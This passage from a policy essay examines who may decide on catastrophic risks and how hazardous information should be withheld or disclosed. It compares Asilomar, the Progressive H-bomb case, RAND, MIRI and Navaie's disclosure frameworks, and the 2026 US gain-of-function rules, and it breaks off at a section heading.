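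The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a wider evidence gap. Good evidence about AI's risks arrives more slowly than its abilities change, and developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Governments may then have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it is too late. METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models, for example, did not appear until November. Redactions widen the gap because researchers who might have corrected or extended METR's work must start without its best evidence.

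Having more than one evaluator would help even if the evidence stayed secret. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If two organisations examined the same material and wrote down their conclusions before comparing them, the public could at least see whether they agreed. A large disagreement would show that the verdict depended heavily on who evaluated the evidence. Agreement would be more convincing if the second evaluator came from outside the small community that produced the first.

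## Who has the right to decide for everyone else

An independent evaluator can help show that a company judged a risk correctly, but not that the company was entitled to take that risk on everyone's behalf. Similarly, a doctor may know that an operation is in a patient's interest and still have no right to perform it without consent.

Likewise, when a whole population is at risk, knowing the size of the risk does not give experts the right to accept it for everyone. Suppose physicists correctly calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, which amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. They cannot determine from physics whether the results would be worth that risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that this judgment has depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratories chose to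 consult. Even sincere, thoughtful scientists may accept risks that most people would not.

### The democratic objection

The objection to leaving such decisions to a closed group of experts has three premises:

1. People exposed to a catastrophic risk are owed a say in whether anyone takes it.
2. They cannot have a meaningful say without information about the risk.
3. Closed expert groups help to decide which risks to take while withholding that information.

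It follows that these groups deny people something they are owed, even when the experts decide correctly.

In the first premise, "a say" has to mean something weaker than a veto, such as a vote for the legislators who make the rules. Almost everything people do puts someone at risk, and if everyone had a veto, a single objector could stop all of it. It is also unclear who should get the vote. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a fair American election would leave out nearly everyone a global pandemic could kill, and no election anywhere includes people who are not yet born.

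The second premise is hard to deny in general. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* points out that elections restrain officials only if voters have the information to judge them. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, compares democratic consent to an ordinary agreement, which is not genuine if one side improperly withheld relevant facts. But Chinen also describes the Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before the attack on Pearl Harbor. If they had told the public what they were reading, Japan would have changed the codes and the Americans would have had nothing more to report. Chinen concludes that democratic principles give only rough guidance about when to allow secrecy. Much depends on what kind of information people need, since someone can decide whether to allow a dangerous experiment nearby without learning how to perform it.

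The third premise applies to some groups more than others. Researchers who discover a dangerous method and keep it to themselves endanger the public much less than researchers who secretly carry out a hazardous experiment. Many experts fall in between, because they base their advice to governments on threat models that voters cannot see.

Most of these groups are private, but that does not justify all their secrecy. In *Why states have no right to privacy*, Mokrosinska (2018) accepts that private associations may have a right to privacy, but argues that governments have no such right against their citizens, to whom they must answer. An expert group has a good claim to keep its members' addresses private, but a much weaker claim to keep secret a decision that could contribute to a pandemic, because that decision concerns everybody. It also cannot claim, as an elected government can, that voters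 gave it the power to keep secrets.

### Democratising the study of risk

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, direct a broader version of this objection at the academic study of existential risk. They argue that the field has been dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that humans should develop into something better, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything else. On the original version of this view, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress.

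Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and only some of those philosophers would accept the second belief. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, who hold the first belief, 90 per cent were men. These figures suggest that the approach is unusual, but they are weak evidence of what the world's population believes. Cremer and Kemp call for surveys to find out.

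Unusual values matter more when the people who hold them have influence. Researchers in the field have advised the British government, and a report by the UN secretary-general mentioned existential risk. Cremer and Kemp worry about what such people might recommend. Bostrom, for example, has suggested that constant worldwide surveillance might be necessary if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation. As a warning, Cremer and Kemp describe how the danger of nuclear war led the United States to let one person order a nuclear attack and to build up unprecedented military secrecy that did not clearly slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

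Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for making the study and management of existential risk more democratic. Humanity's future is a shared project, so nobody's views should be excluded without a compelling argument. They also argue that diverse groups make better judgements, citing work by Hong and Page in which a diverse group outperformed a more uniform group of individually better problem-solvers. Finally, voters act as a safeguard, because they are unlikely to approve a plan that might kill a large share of them.

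Only the first reason concerns authority. The other two are predictions that democracy will produce better decisions, and they would no longer hold if experts judged better than citizens. The safeguard could also block useful measures. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

They propose four remedies:

- Study the chance of extinction separately from the ethical questions of how bad it would be and what future is worth wanting.
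- State the moral and factual assumptions behind each risk analysis.
- Adopt better methods of risk assessment from fields such as climate science.
- Recruit people with more varied beliefs and backgrounds, and put the field's policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of ordinary citizens for approval.

None of these requires anyone to publish a dangerous method. The last would still be difficult if the reasons for a policy were hazardous to disclose, as some advocates of stockpiling respirators believe theirs are. An assembly that could not hear those reasons could approve the policy only on trust.

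### Kant's test and Sidgwick's secret morality

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political secrecy in 1795. He held that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the principle someone acts on. Under this test, an official should not carry out a policy that would be impossible to carry out if people knew its principle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test applies to the principle behind an action, not to every detail of the action, and that passing it does not prove a principle is just. The result also depends on how generally one states the principle. "Raid the gang's headquarters on Tuesday" fails, because the gang would leave before the raid, but "surprise criminals when a court permits it" passes. The test would forbid harmless secrets if officials had to state their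 principles very precisely, and it would forbid almost nothing if they could be as vague as they liked.

The philosopher David Luban suggests a way to narrow this gap. If a policy would fail once people knew about it, that counts against the policy only when they would have good moral grounds for thwarting it. This test favours a rule of withholding methods that could help someone cause a pandemic, since the people it would frustrate are mostly would-be murderers. But it counts against withholding whatever might turn the public against a laboratory, because the laboratory's neighbours might have good reasons to object.

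Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce, and he thought that some acts are right only if they stay secret. A lie may occasionally do good, for instance, but if everyone openly accepted this, people would object less to lying in general. Utilitarians might therefore be right to lie secretly while publicly condemning lying. Sidgwick added that the belief that secrecy can make an act right should itself be kept fairly secret.

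Critics use the name "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, for the idea that an enlightened few should follow rules hidden from everyone else. Sidgwick would also keep the concealment itself secret, which Luban thinks makes the view "conspiratorial utilitarianism". One objection is that nobody outside the few can check whether they are enlightened. Another is that the policy undermines itself if people suspect it. Someone who believes that biosecurity experts follow Sidgwick has no reason to trust them when they say a danger is real or under control.

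Sidgwick's argument still has some force for attention hazards, since an expert who announces "we are not discussing this" has already done some of the harm by drawing attention to the topic.

### Open rules for keeping secrets

In his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that citizens should judge their government's policies, but that for some policies "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". He argued that a government may keep a particular matter secret only if it has openly justified allowing that kind of secrecy, so that citizens can judge the rule without knowing the secret.

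*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that people accept many laws whose details they have never read because they accept the process that produced them. In the same way, they can authorise secret policies if they have set limits on what officials may hide and can hold those officials to account. Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that even a serious need for secrecy does not by itself give a government the right to keep a secret.

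Thompson's test rules out secrets that nobody outside the group suspects, which *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls deep secrets. When a secret is shallow, people know that something is being withheld, so they can ask for it, protest or vote against those responsible. They can do none of this about a deep secret, and freedom of information laws do not help, because people cannot request a document they have no reason to think exists.

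Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret shared among officials from rival parties and departments is therefore shallower than one kept by a few like-minded colleagues, even if the public suspects neither. Pozen argues that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones, because the people who keep them never have to give reasons to anyone who might disagree.

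For a data hazard, a shallow secret is usually enough. The researchers who withheld the sequence of botulinum toxin H said so publicly, and an attacker learned little from that. An idea hazard is harder, because admitting that there is a secret about a subject may give away the idea. One answer comes from freedom of information law, under which American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists (a Glomar response). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason why this practice should fail Kant's test, provided that the public can debate the permitted grounds for secrecy and someone checks how officials use them. A particular secret can then be deep even though the rule that protects it is public.

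### Asilomar

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 were setting rules for their own research. They met to discuss restarting DNA experiments they had paused after a group led by Paul Berg publicly called for it. About 140 people attended, most of them molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and some 16 journalists. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health built on their recommendations in guidelines it issued in 1976.

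Nobody represented the general public, the people who lived near the laboratories, or the technicians and cleaners who would have been among the first exposed in an accident. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, argued in an open letter that those most at risk should help to decide. The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans, partly because they doubted that the conference could agree on such large questions in a few days.

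Leaving biological weapons out of the discussion at Asilomar was a serious omission, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to them. Discussing them would hardly have stopped the programme. But by considering only safety, the scientists decided which dangers counted before anyone else could comment.

Senator Edward Kennedy praised the Asilomar scientists' sense of responsibility but objected that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The second sentence is a little unfair, because the pause was public and the journalists could report everything once the conference ended. Asilomar therefore does well on Kant's test and involved no deep secret. It does worse on the first premise of the democratic objection, since people outside science learned about the decision but had no part in it.

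The scientists at Asilomar probably decided correctly, although the question was not theirs alone to decide. Their technical judgement has held up well. No known epidemic has come from the research they allowed, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

### The *Progressive* case

Four years later, an American magazine tried to take a decision away from experts. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, had pieced the principle together from public sources and interviews. He and the editor, Erwin Knoll, believed that secrecy let a small security elite control nuclear policy by making everyone else feel unqualified to discuss it. They wanted to show that an amateur could work out the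 most famous nuclear secret.

The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. In *Secrecy in Three Acts*, Galison treats the 1946 and 1954 versions of this law as a turning point, when American secrecy spread from matters such as troop positions to a whole field of physical science. The government read the law as covering information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person was a private citizen who had never seen a classified document.

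In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He weighed the violation of press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article against the chance of contributing to a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it. Some of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read it but could not discuss it freely with their clients.

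The order soon became pointless. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, then wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether the order had been constitutional.

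The design of the hydrogen bomb was a shallow secret, since everyone knew that it existed and that the government was hiding it. Congress had also passed the secrecy law openly. By Thompson's test, this made the secret easier to defend than much of what expert groups withhold today. Morland had a stronger complaint about the wider secrecy system, which was broad enough to discourage debate, yet through carelessness the secret was available in a library.

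Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb. That is weak evidence that it was harmless, because a government that had used the article would be unlikely to admit it. There is also little sign that the article gave citizens more control over nuclear weapons. Much of what they needed to know for that, such as how many weapons existed and what they were for, had nothing to do with how the bomb worked.

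### Consent to publication

Morland's critics could apply the democratic objection to him too. If people are owed a say before anyone exposes them to a catastrophic risk, they were owed one before he published in *The Progressive*, whose editor was also unelected. People in India or Brazil had no more influence over that editor than over the US Department of Energy.

Withholding information often imposes risks too, so both withholding and publishing need justifying, but publication is the choice that later voters cannot reverse. The democratic objection therefore supports having some accepted procedure rather than disclosure in general, so that neither a laboratory nor a magazine decides alone.

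Often no such procedure exists, or the people who run it are hiding their own misconduct. Someone who discovers this can usually reveal that a secret programme exists without revealing how its products work. Once others know about the programme, they can demand an explanation, and the disclosure helps an attacker much less than a technical description would.

### Cleared legislators, citizen panels and delay

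Telling the public's representatives is one way to give the public a say without telling everyone. *Secret Government* argues that legislators deliberate better behind closed doors, provided the participants are suitably chosen and outsiders can hold them to account. Liam Byrne's request that Anthropic give his parliamentary committee METR's full report in confidence rests on a similar idea.

American experience shows how such an arrangement can fail. When the president considers a covert operation exceptionally sensitive, the law allows the administration to notify only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight. Pozen reports that under George W. Bush these briefings led to little resistance. The members usually could not bring their expert staff or discuss the briefings with colleagues, and they had no real power to stop a plan. They also risked coming to think like insiders.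 Pozen thinks the most important reform would be to admit staff with security clearances.

More staff would mean more people who could leak. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 1 per cent per person per year, there would be a 33 per cent chance that at least one of eight legislators would leak a secret within five years. If each brought one adviser, the chance of a leak from the group would be 55 per cent. Bush officials worried about leaks from Congress, but Pozen knows of no evidence they gave to support this fear. If the real rate were a tenth as high, the advisers would raise the risk only from about 4 to 8 per cent, which may be worth accepting so that legislators understand what they are hearing.

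Citizen panels can make sound decisions about risky research. In 1976, after Harvard planned a laboratory for the kind of research discussed at Asilomar, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents to study them. None of the members worked in the field. After several months of hearings, they recommended that the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the federal guidelines, and the council wrote these recommendations into law in 1977. The board reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, but its involvement gave the decision the backing of people who would live with the consequences.

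The Cambridge board could hear its evidence in public, but a panel on a secret danger would have to be small enough to keep the secret and large enough to represent the population. If 10 per cent of people hold some view, a random panel of 12 has a 28 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. With 50 members that chance falls to about half a per cent, but at the same illustrative leak rate the chance of a leak within a year rises from 11 to 39 per cent. The organisers could avoid most of this problem by giving the panel only a general description of the danger. The panel could then decide what level of risk is acceptable and leave cleared experts to judge which experiments exceed it, though it would have to trust those experts to apply its standard honestly.

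Delayed publication avoids the choice between a small panel and a large one, because everyone eventually sees the evidence. Officials who know that their reasons will become public may also take more care over them. But people who learn about a decision 30 years later can no longer change it, and if it led to the worst kind of catastrophe, nobody may be left to hold the officials responsible. Some technical details will never be safe to release. The reasons for a decision, the names of those who made it and any votes against it usually become safe much sooner than the technical details, so they can be published first.

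## Rules proposed for handling hazardous information

People who disagree about a secret may still accept the procedure that produced it. Most of the procedures proposed so far are narrow, and guide a researcher, an organisation or a government in dealing with one finding at a time. They differ mainly in how they answer five questions:

- Is information open or secret unless someone decides otherwise?
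- Who decides?
- Who outside the group checks the decision?
- Does the restriction expire?
- Can the public find out that it exists?

### What to say in a discussion

The least restrictive rules rely on individuals to watch what they say. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) advises newcomers on a BlueDot Impact course not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology. It recommends discussing well-known historical cases instead, concentrating on defences that work against many threats, and consulting others before publishing anything. It also allows anyone to interrupt a conversation that is becoming dangerous, or to quietly change the subject if objecting would draw attention to the hazard.

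These rules still allow a lot of discussion. A group can imagine an extremely deadly and contagious virus, as long as nobody speculates about its biology. It can discuss the fact that some companies sell DNA without adequate checks, but should not list them.

Bakerlee and Alexanian support their caution with a hypothetical example. A weapon design accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and would become widely known in ten years anyway. If someone reveals it now, people can misuse it for 30 years instead of 20, so the risk from it rises by half. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but in their example the increase is 2.5 per cent of the existing risk. If the chance of a catastrophe was 2 per cent to begin with, it would rise to 2.05 per cent. That increase is a fiftieth of the figure they give, though still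 a great deal of harm for one conversation to do.

Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that there is more reason to discuss a hazard with someone well placed to reduce it. A vaccine developer might start work on a defence, whereas most members of a reading group could only repeat what they had heard. A speaker can therefore consider whether the listener would do anything differently after hearing the information, and withhold it if not.

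A literature summary by Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start charitable projects, describes another test, based on how much effect the information could have and how rare it is. Information that could have only a small effect needs no special care. If information could have a large effect but many people already know it, controlling its use makes more sense than controlling its spread, as when governments outlaw a weapon whose design is public. Secrecy is worth considering only for information that is both powerful and rare. Specialists may misjudge rarity because they tend to assume that other people know what they know.

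Some people disclose hazardous information because they expect someone less responsible to do so soon. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that even simple ideas can take a long time to surface, and point out that Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace. Their argument is stronger for biology than for software, where separate groups have found the same flaw within weeks.

These norms are easy to follow, but each speaker judges their own case. No outsider has to check a decision to stay silent, and the silence has no end date and leaves no record. The advice to consult senior colleagues is a mild version of the principle of conformity, and it guards against one person's bad judgement. It may also strengthen the deference that Montazeri described among newcomers. The guidance lists Alexanian as a contact and mentions that Alexanian is not a grantmaker, presumably because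 people hesitate to admit a mistake to someone who might fund them. Bakerlee and Alexanian agree with the complaint that such caution is awful for clear thinking.

### RAND's forms and scores

An organisation can rely less on individual instinct by making researchers write their reasons down. In October 2025 Atanda and colleagues proposed a procedure for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. It has four steps:

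1. **Before the project:** The lead researcher answers up to ten questions, which takes about half an hour. The opening question is whether the project is likely to reveal a new kind of information hazard, create a new example of a known kind or make an existing hazard worse. If the answer is no and managers agree, the form ends there. Otherwise the researcher describes the information, who might misuse it, how much harm they could do, how to reduce the risk and what benefits secrecy would sacrifice.
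2. **Early in the project:** Within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the midpoint, the team answers 16 more detailed questions. It scores four answers about likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and four about consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).
3. **Scoring:** The team averages each set of scores and converts the averages into "anchored" scores. A five-by-five grid then gives the project's risk group.
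4. **At the end:** The team repeats both forms before publishing, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

Each risk group comes with a recommended action.

| Risk group | Action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
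| Critical | Do not do the research |

When a hazard seems new, severe or hard to judge, managers can convene an independent review entity, a board of RAND staff and outside experts. The board advises the managers, who make the decision.

### The pumpkin contest

Suppose a team plans to study whether people could rig the online vote in a village's giant-pumpkin contest. The lead researcher answers "maybe" to the opening question. The most likely culprit is a jealous gardener, the harm would be an undeserved trophy, and the benefit would be a fairer contest. The managers approve the study.

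Six weeks later, the team has found a way to vote repeatedly. The team scores the likelihood questions 2, 3, 3 and 4, for an average of 3, and the consequence questions 1, 2, 2 and 3, for an average of 2. If anchoring leaves these averages unchanged, the project falls into the intermediate group. The team may then report that the vote is easy to rig, but must leave out the method and the voting records.

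Near the end of the project, the team learns that 300 schools use the same software to elect student councils. The team has to fill in the forms again, so it can raise its consequence scores, which could move the project into a stricter group. The managers might ask the board for advice.

The recommended action keeps the method from cheats but doesn't help the supplier repair the software, because the team leaves out the details the supplier needs. Under coordinated disclosure, the team would tell the supplier first and publish once the software was fixed or a deadline had passed. Atanda and colleagues offer their list of actions only as a starting point, so the managers could add this step, but a busy manager might follow the list as written.

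A more serious problem is that the scores are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Atanda and colleagues adapted their likelihood scale from one used by US intelligence agencies, and merged its two lowest bands into one that runs up to 20 per cent. A finding with a 0.01 per cent chance of contributing to a catastrophe would therefore get the same likelihood score as one with a 15 per cent chance. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 in the first case and 15 million in the second. The grid works badly for unlikely but grave events, which are the main reason to worry about information hazards. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest calculating the expected harm directly.

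Averaging can also hide an alarming answer. Consequence scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2, the same average as the pumpkin contest. Managers are supposed to read the written answers as well as the scores, which should catch the most obvious cases.

The researchers also assess their own work, so someone eager to publish can answer no to the opening question. Managers have to agree, but they may understand the project less well, and they too benefit from publications. Atanda and colleagues tried their questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects, but did not report whether two teams would give the same project similar scores. Restrictions have no expiry date, and RAND does not have to announce them, although Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions consider publishing statistics or anonymised summaries of their decisions.

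### Secrecy by default at MIRI

Under RAND's rules, researchers publish unless the assessment gives them a reason not to. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted the opposite default for its AI research. Nate Soares, who then ran it, announced that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone made an explicit decision to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI worried that its insights might help others build powerful AI sooner. It also wanted researchers to follow ideas without first asking whether they would be safe to publish.

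A blanket rule of withholding results reveals less than deciding case by case. Flerov could infer a secret bomb project because American physicists had suddenly stopped publishing, but outsiders learn little from one more withheld result when an institute withholds nearly everything. A blanket rule also saves researchers from having to score every project, but it prevents outsiders from correcting the work or building on it.

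In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had kept private had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. By 2024 the institute had made policy and public communication its priorities, and secrecy helps little with either.

Most ambitious research fails, so MIRI's failure does not show that its secrecy was a mistake. But other researchers cannot examine most of what MIRI tried, and may waste years repeating it. They also cannot tell whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from the world. MIRI had announced its rule, which would partly satisfy Thompson's test for democratic secrecy, but it set no date for reconsidering individual results, and no outside body checked its decisions.

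### A disclosure ladder with a public log

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes openness the default for AI safety research and requires a record of every exception. Researchers would choose one of four levels of disclosure:

- **Public:** Anyone can see the code, the results and, where the law allows, the data.
- **Public with redactions:** Researchers remove dangerous details, such as prompts that make a model misbehave, and record why.
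- **Controlled access:** Vetted outsiders receive the sensitive material so that they can check the work.
- **Delayed release:** Researchers announce now that they are withholding something and why, and release it once the risk has fallen.

Controlled access is a form of tiered access, in which only vetted people can see the more hazardous information. Researchers have already used a tiered scheme for data on toxins redesigned with AI. Navaie compares tiered access to how drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not their manufacturing methods. Similarly, an AI company could publish the evidence for a safety claim without revealing how it built the model.

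A committee would have to approve each restriction. Its members would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert on the subject. The committee would have to state who might misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider the restriction. A public log would show the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date, and the names of the members who signed. Anyone could challenge a restriction. A new committee would then review it, and at least half its members would be new to the case.

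In the pumpkin study, the committee could give the method to the software supplier, tell the village that it was withholding something, and set a review date after the next contest. In Pozen's terms this would be a shallow secret, because the villagers would know enough to ask questions. The log works less well for an idea hazard. If the log recorded that a company was withholding a much cheaper way to train AI models, its rivals would learn that one exists. The committee could describe the material more vaguely, but outsiders would then find the restriction harder to challenge.

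A review date is also weaker than an automatic deadline like Project Zero's, because a restriction could stay in place past its review date until somebody noticed and complained.

Navaie warns that without such a procedure, the exception for hazardous information could become a cover for "selective opacity". The ladder does not entirely remove this danger, because companies can use the same four levels to protect commercial secrets. A company may also replace the outside expert with its own safety staff if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but any claim to have reduced a catastrophic risk would still need a named outside reviewer. The log would be more useful if companies had to record whether each restriction was for safety, commercial reasons or both. The required threat model should also help, since a company protecting only its profits would struggle to explain who might misuse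 the information.

There may not be enough outside reviewers. Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, if researchers in the field seldom check published claims, it may be hard to find experts to examine unpublished ones.

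### Sharing risk models and incident reports

Deciding how much to reveal about a threat model raises similar difficulties. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI, for instance by breaking a possible attack into steps and giving each a probability. Participants supported sharing general conclusions widely and reserving detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested that what each organisation sees should depend on its security clearance or legal responsibilities.

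Workshop participants did not settle who would choose the trusted bodies. Governments grant security clearances mainly to their own citizens, so a system based on clearances would exclude most foreign experts, including some who could find mistakes or build defences. Participants also thought a model's structure might often be more useful to share than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. That makes sense for researchers who want to check one another's reasoning, but an attacker may care more about the list of steps than about the probabilities, particularly in biology.

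Companies also have a reason to stay quiet about a danger that no one can fix yet, since reporting it could lead to lawsuits or lost customers. Participants suggested legal protection for those who report early. They also wanted a trusted body, independent of government and industry, to collect reports. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was created because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

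As part of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, governments and companies promised in November 2026 to share alerts about serious AI incidents. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the agreement, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the agreement sets no deadlines.

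Alerts need enough detail to be useful, but every recipient could leak them. If five people at each of the 16 signatories read an alert, and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking it (the illustrative rate used earlier), the chance of a leak within a year would be 55 per cent. Such alerts are therefore best for dangers that recipients can remove quickly, such as a flaw in software they all use. For a danger that would last for years, a smaller group would be safer.

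### US policy in late 2026

Governments, unlike the other rule-makers, can withhold large amounts of research money. The US Government's July 2026 policy requires scientists applying for federal life-science funding to state in writing whether their work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might be, a committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution helps assess the risks and benefits. A single federal review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, on whether the project falls under the ban.

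This body is supposed to provide the outside check. It will include officials and experts in subjects from microbiology to ethics. It must name its members and report on its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive details. The funding agencies set it up, so it is independent of the researchers but not of the government.

The process still begins with researchers judging their own work. Each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects are not dangerous. Someone who made one false statement a year would therefore have at most a 68 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of having one audited within four years. The auditors would still have to recognise the danger.

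Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. So can those who fail to recognise and report an unexpected danger, which may discourage them from admitting mistakes. Atanda and colleagues cite a proposal by Snyder and others for a more forgiving system, in which an independent authority would offer technical help and let people report incidents without punishment.

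The policy restricts publication much less than it restricts research. As a condition of a grant, a funding agency can require precautions with information, such as warning a journal before submitting a paper. Journals are encouraged, but not required, to review potentially dangerous papers more strictly. In a summary of the policy, the US Government says it does not intend to impede publication.

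Under the 1985 presidential directive that hampered the H5N1 review, research is either open or classified, which may limit even these conditions. If the directive still applies, requiring a scientist to withhold a method may conflict with it unless a statute allows the restriction. *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* (Imperiale and Relman, 2017) notes that the 1982 report behind the directive had allowed for "gray areas", where limited restrictions short of classification were appropriate. The report's criteria included whether a finding had near-term military uses and whether adversaries already had it. Most of the disputed papers in biology belong in these gray areas.

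Those disputes also show the limits of the government's advisory board. According to Atanda and colleagues, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity was meant to help with difficult experiments whenever needed. But the government has rarely consulted it, and the board stopped giving that kind of help after the H5N1 dispute. In 2023 the board concluded that federal policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant research, and asked for wider coverage, clearer definitions and faster guidance. The 2026 policy covers more research, but critics doubt that its definitions are clearer.

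Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation think the new US rules on risky pathogen research are too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Huxiu, a Chinese news site, adds that 40 projects paused in 2025 will stay paused for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology argued in a press statement that stopping the research covered by the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

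Agencies had until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own committees. Potentially dangerous research remains suspended until both the guidance and the review body are in place. A delay in either would therefore prolong the suspension, including for projects that turn out to be harmless.

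The ban covers only federal funding, although officials are considering wider rules. It would not have stopped the synthesis of horsepox, because a private company paid for that work and a Canadian university carried it out.

### How the rules compare

The table summarises how each rule answers the five questions. The answers for software describe the usual practice of coordinated disclosure.

| Rule | Default | Who decides | Outside check | Expiry | Public record |
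|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance | Avoid new threats | The speaker | None required | None | None |
| Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | Publish after a fix or deadline | The finder | None required | Usually automatic | Varies |
| RAND's framework | Publish | Managers | Optional and advisory | None | Optional |
| MIRI's 2018 policy | Withhold | The institute | None | None | Of the rule only |
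| Navaie's proposal | Publish | A committee | At least one outsider | Review date | Yes |
| US policy of 2026 | Publish, but do not fund the most dangerous work | The funding agency | Federal review body | None for the ban | Annual report |

Few of these rules limit how long a restriction lasts, so unnecessary restrictions accumulate. Suppose an organisation imposes ten restrictions a year, and each year a fifth of those still necessary become unnecessary, perhaps because someone else publishes the result or a defence appears. If nobody reviews them, 100 restrictions will be in force after ten years, and about 64 will be unnecessary. If a committee reviews each one every two years and makes no mistakes, only about five will be unnecessary.

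Those reviews take time. In the tenth year the committee would have to reconsider about 25 old restrictions as well as decide on ten new ones. Committees also delay urgent decisions. A 90-day review, as in the US policy, would last three times as long as the 30 days that Project Zero plans to give software companies from 2028. It would also use up more than a third of the head start, about eight months, that defenders get from early access to the best AI models.

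An organisation could reduce the work of reviewing restrictions by letting them lapse unless someone renews them. This would be reasonable for most software flaws, but an overworked committee could then release a dangerous biological method by missing a date. For findings that could contribute to a catastrophe, it would be safer to keep the restriction until someone decides to lift it, and to publish the number of overdue reviews so outsiders can see when a committee has stopped doing its job.

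## Three disclosure decisions examined

Between 2022 and 2026, several groups that found a biological danger had to decide whom to tell, mostly without an accepted procedure. Enough is now public about three of these decisions to compare them. One concerns a kind of bacterium that does not yet exist, another concerns a flaw in the checks on DNA orders, and the third concerns evidence that AI systems help people with dangerous biology. The people involved all eventually published, but they waited for different lengths of time and left out different things.

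### Mirror bacteria

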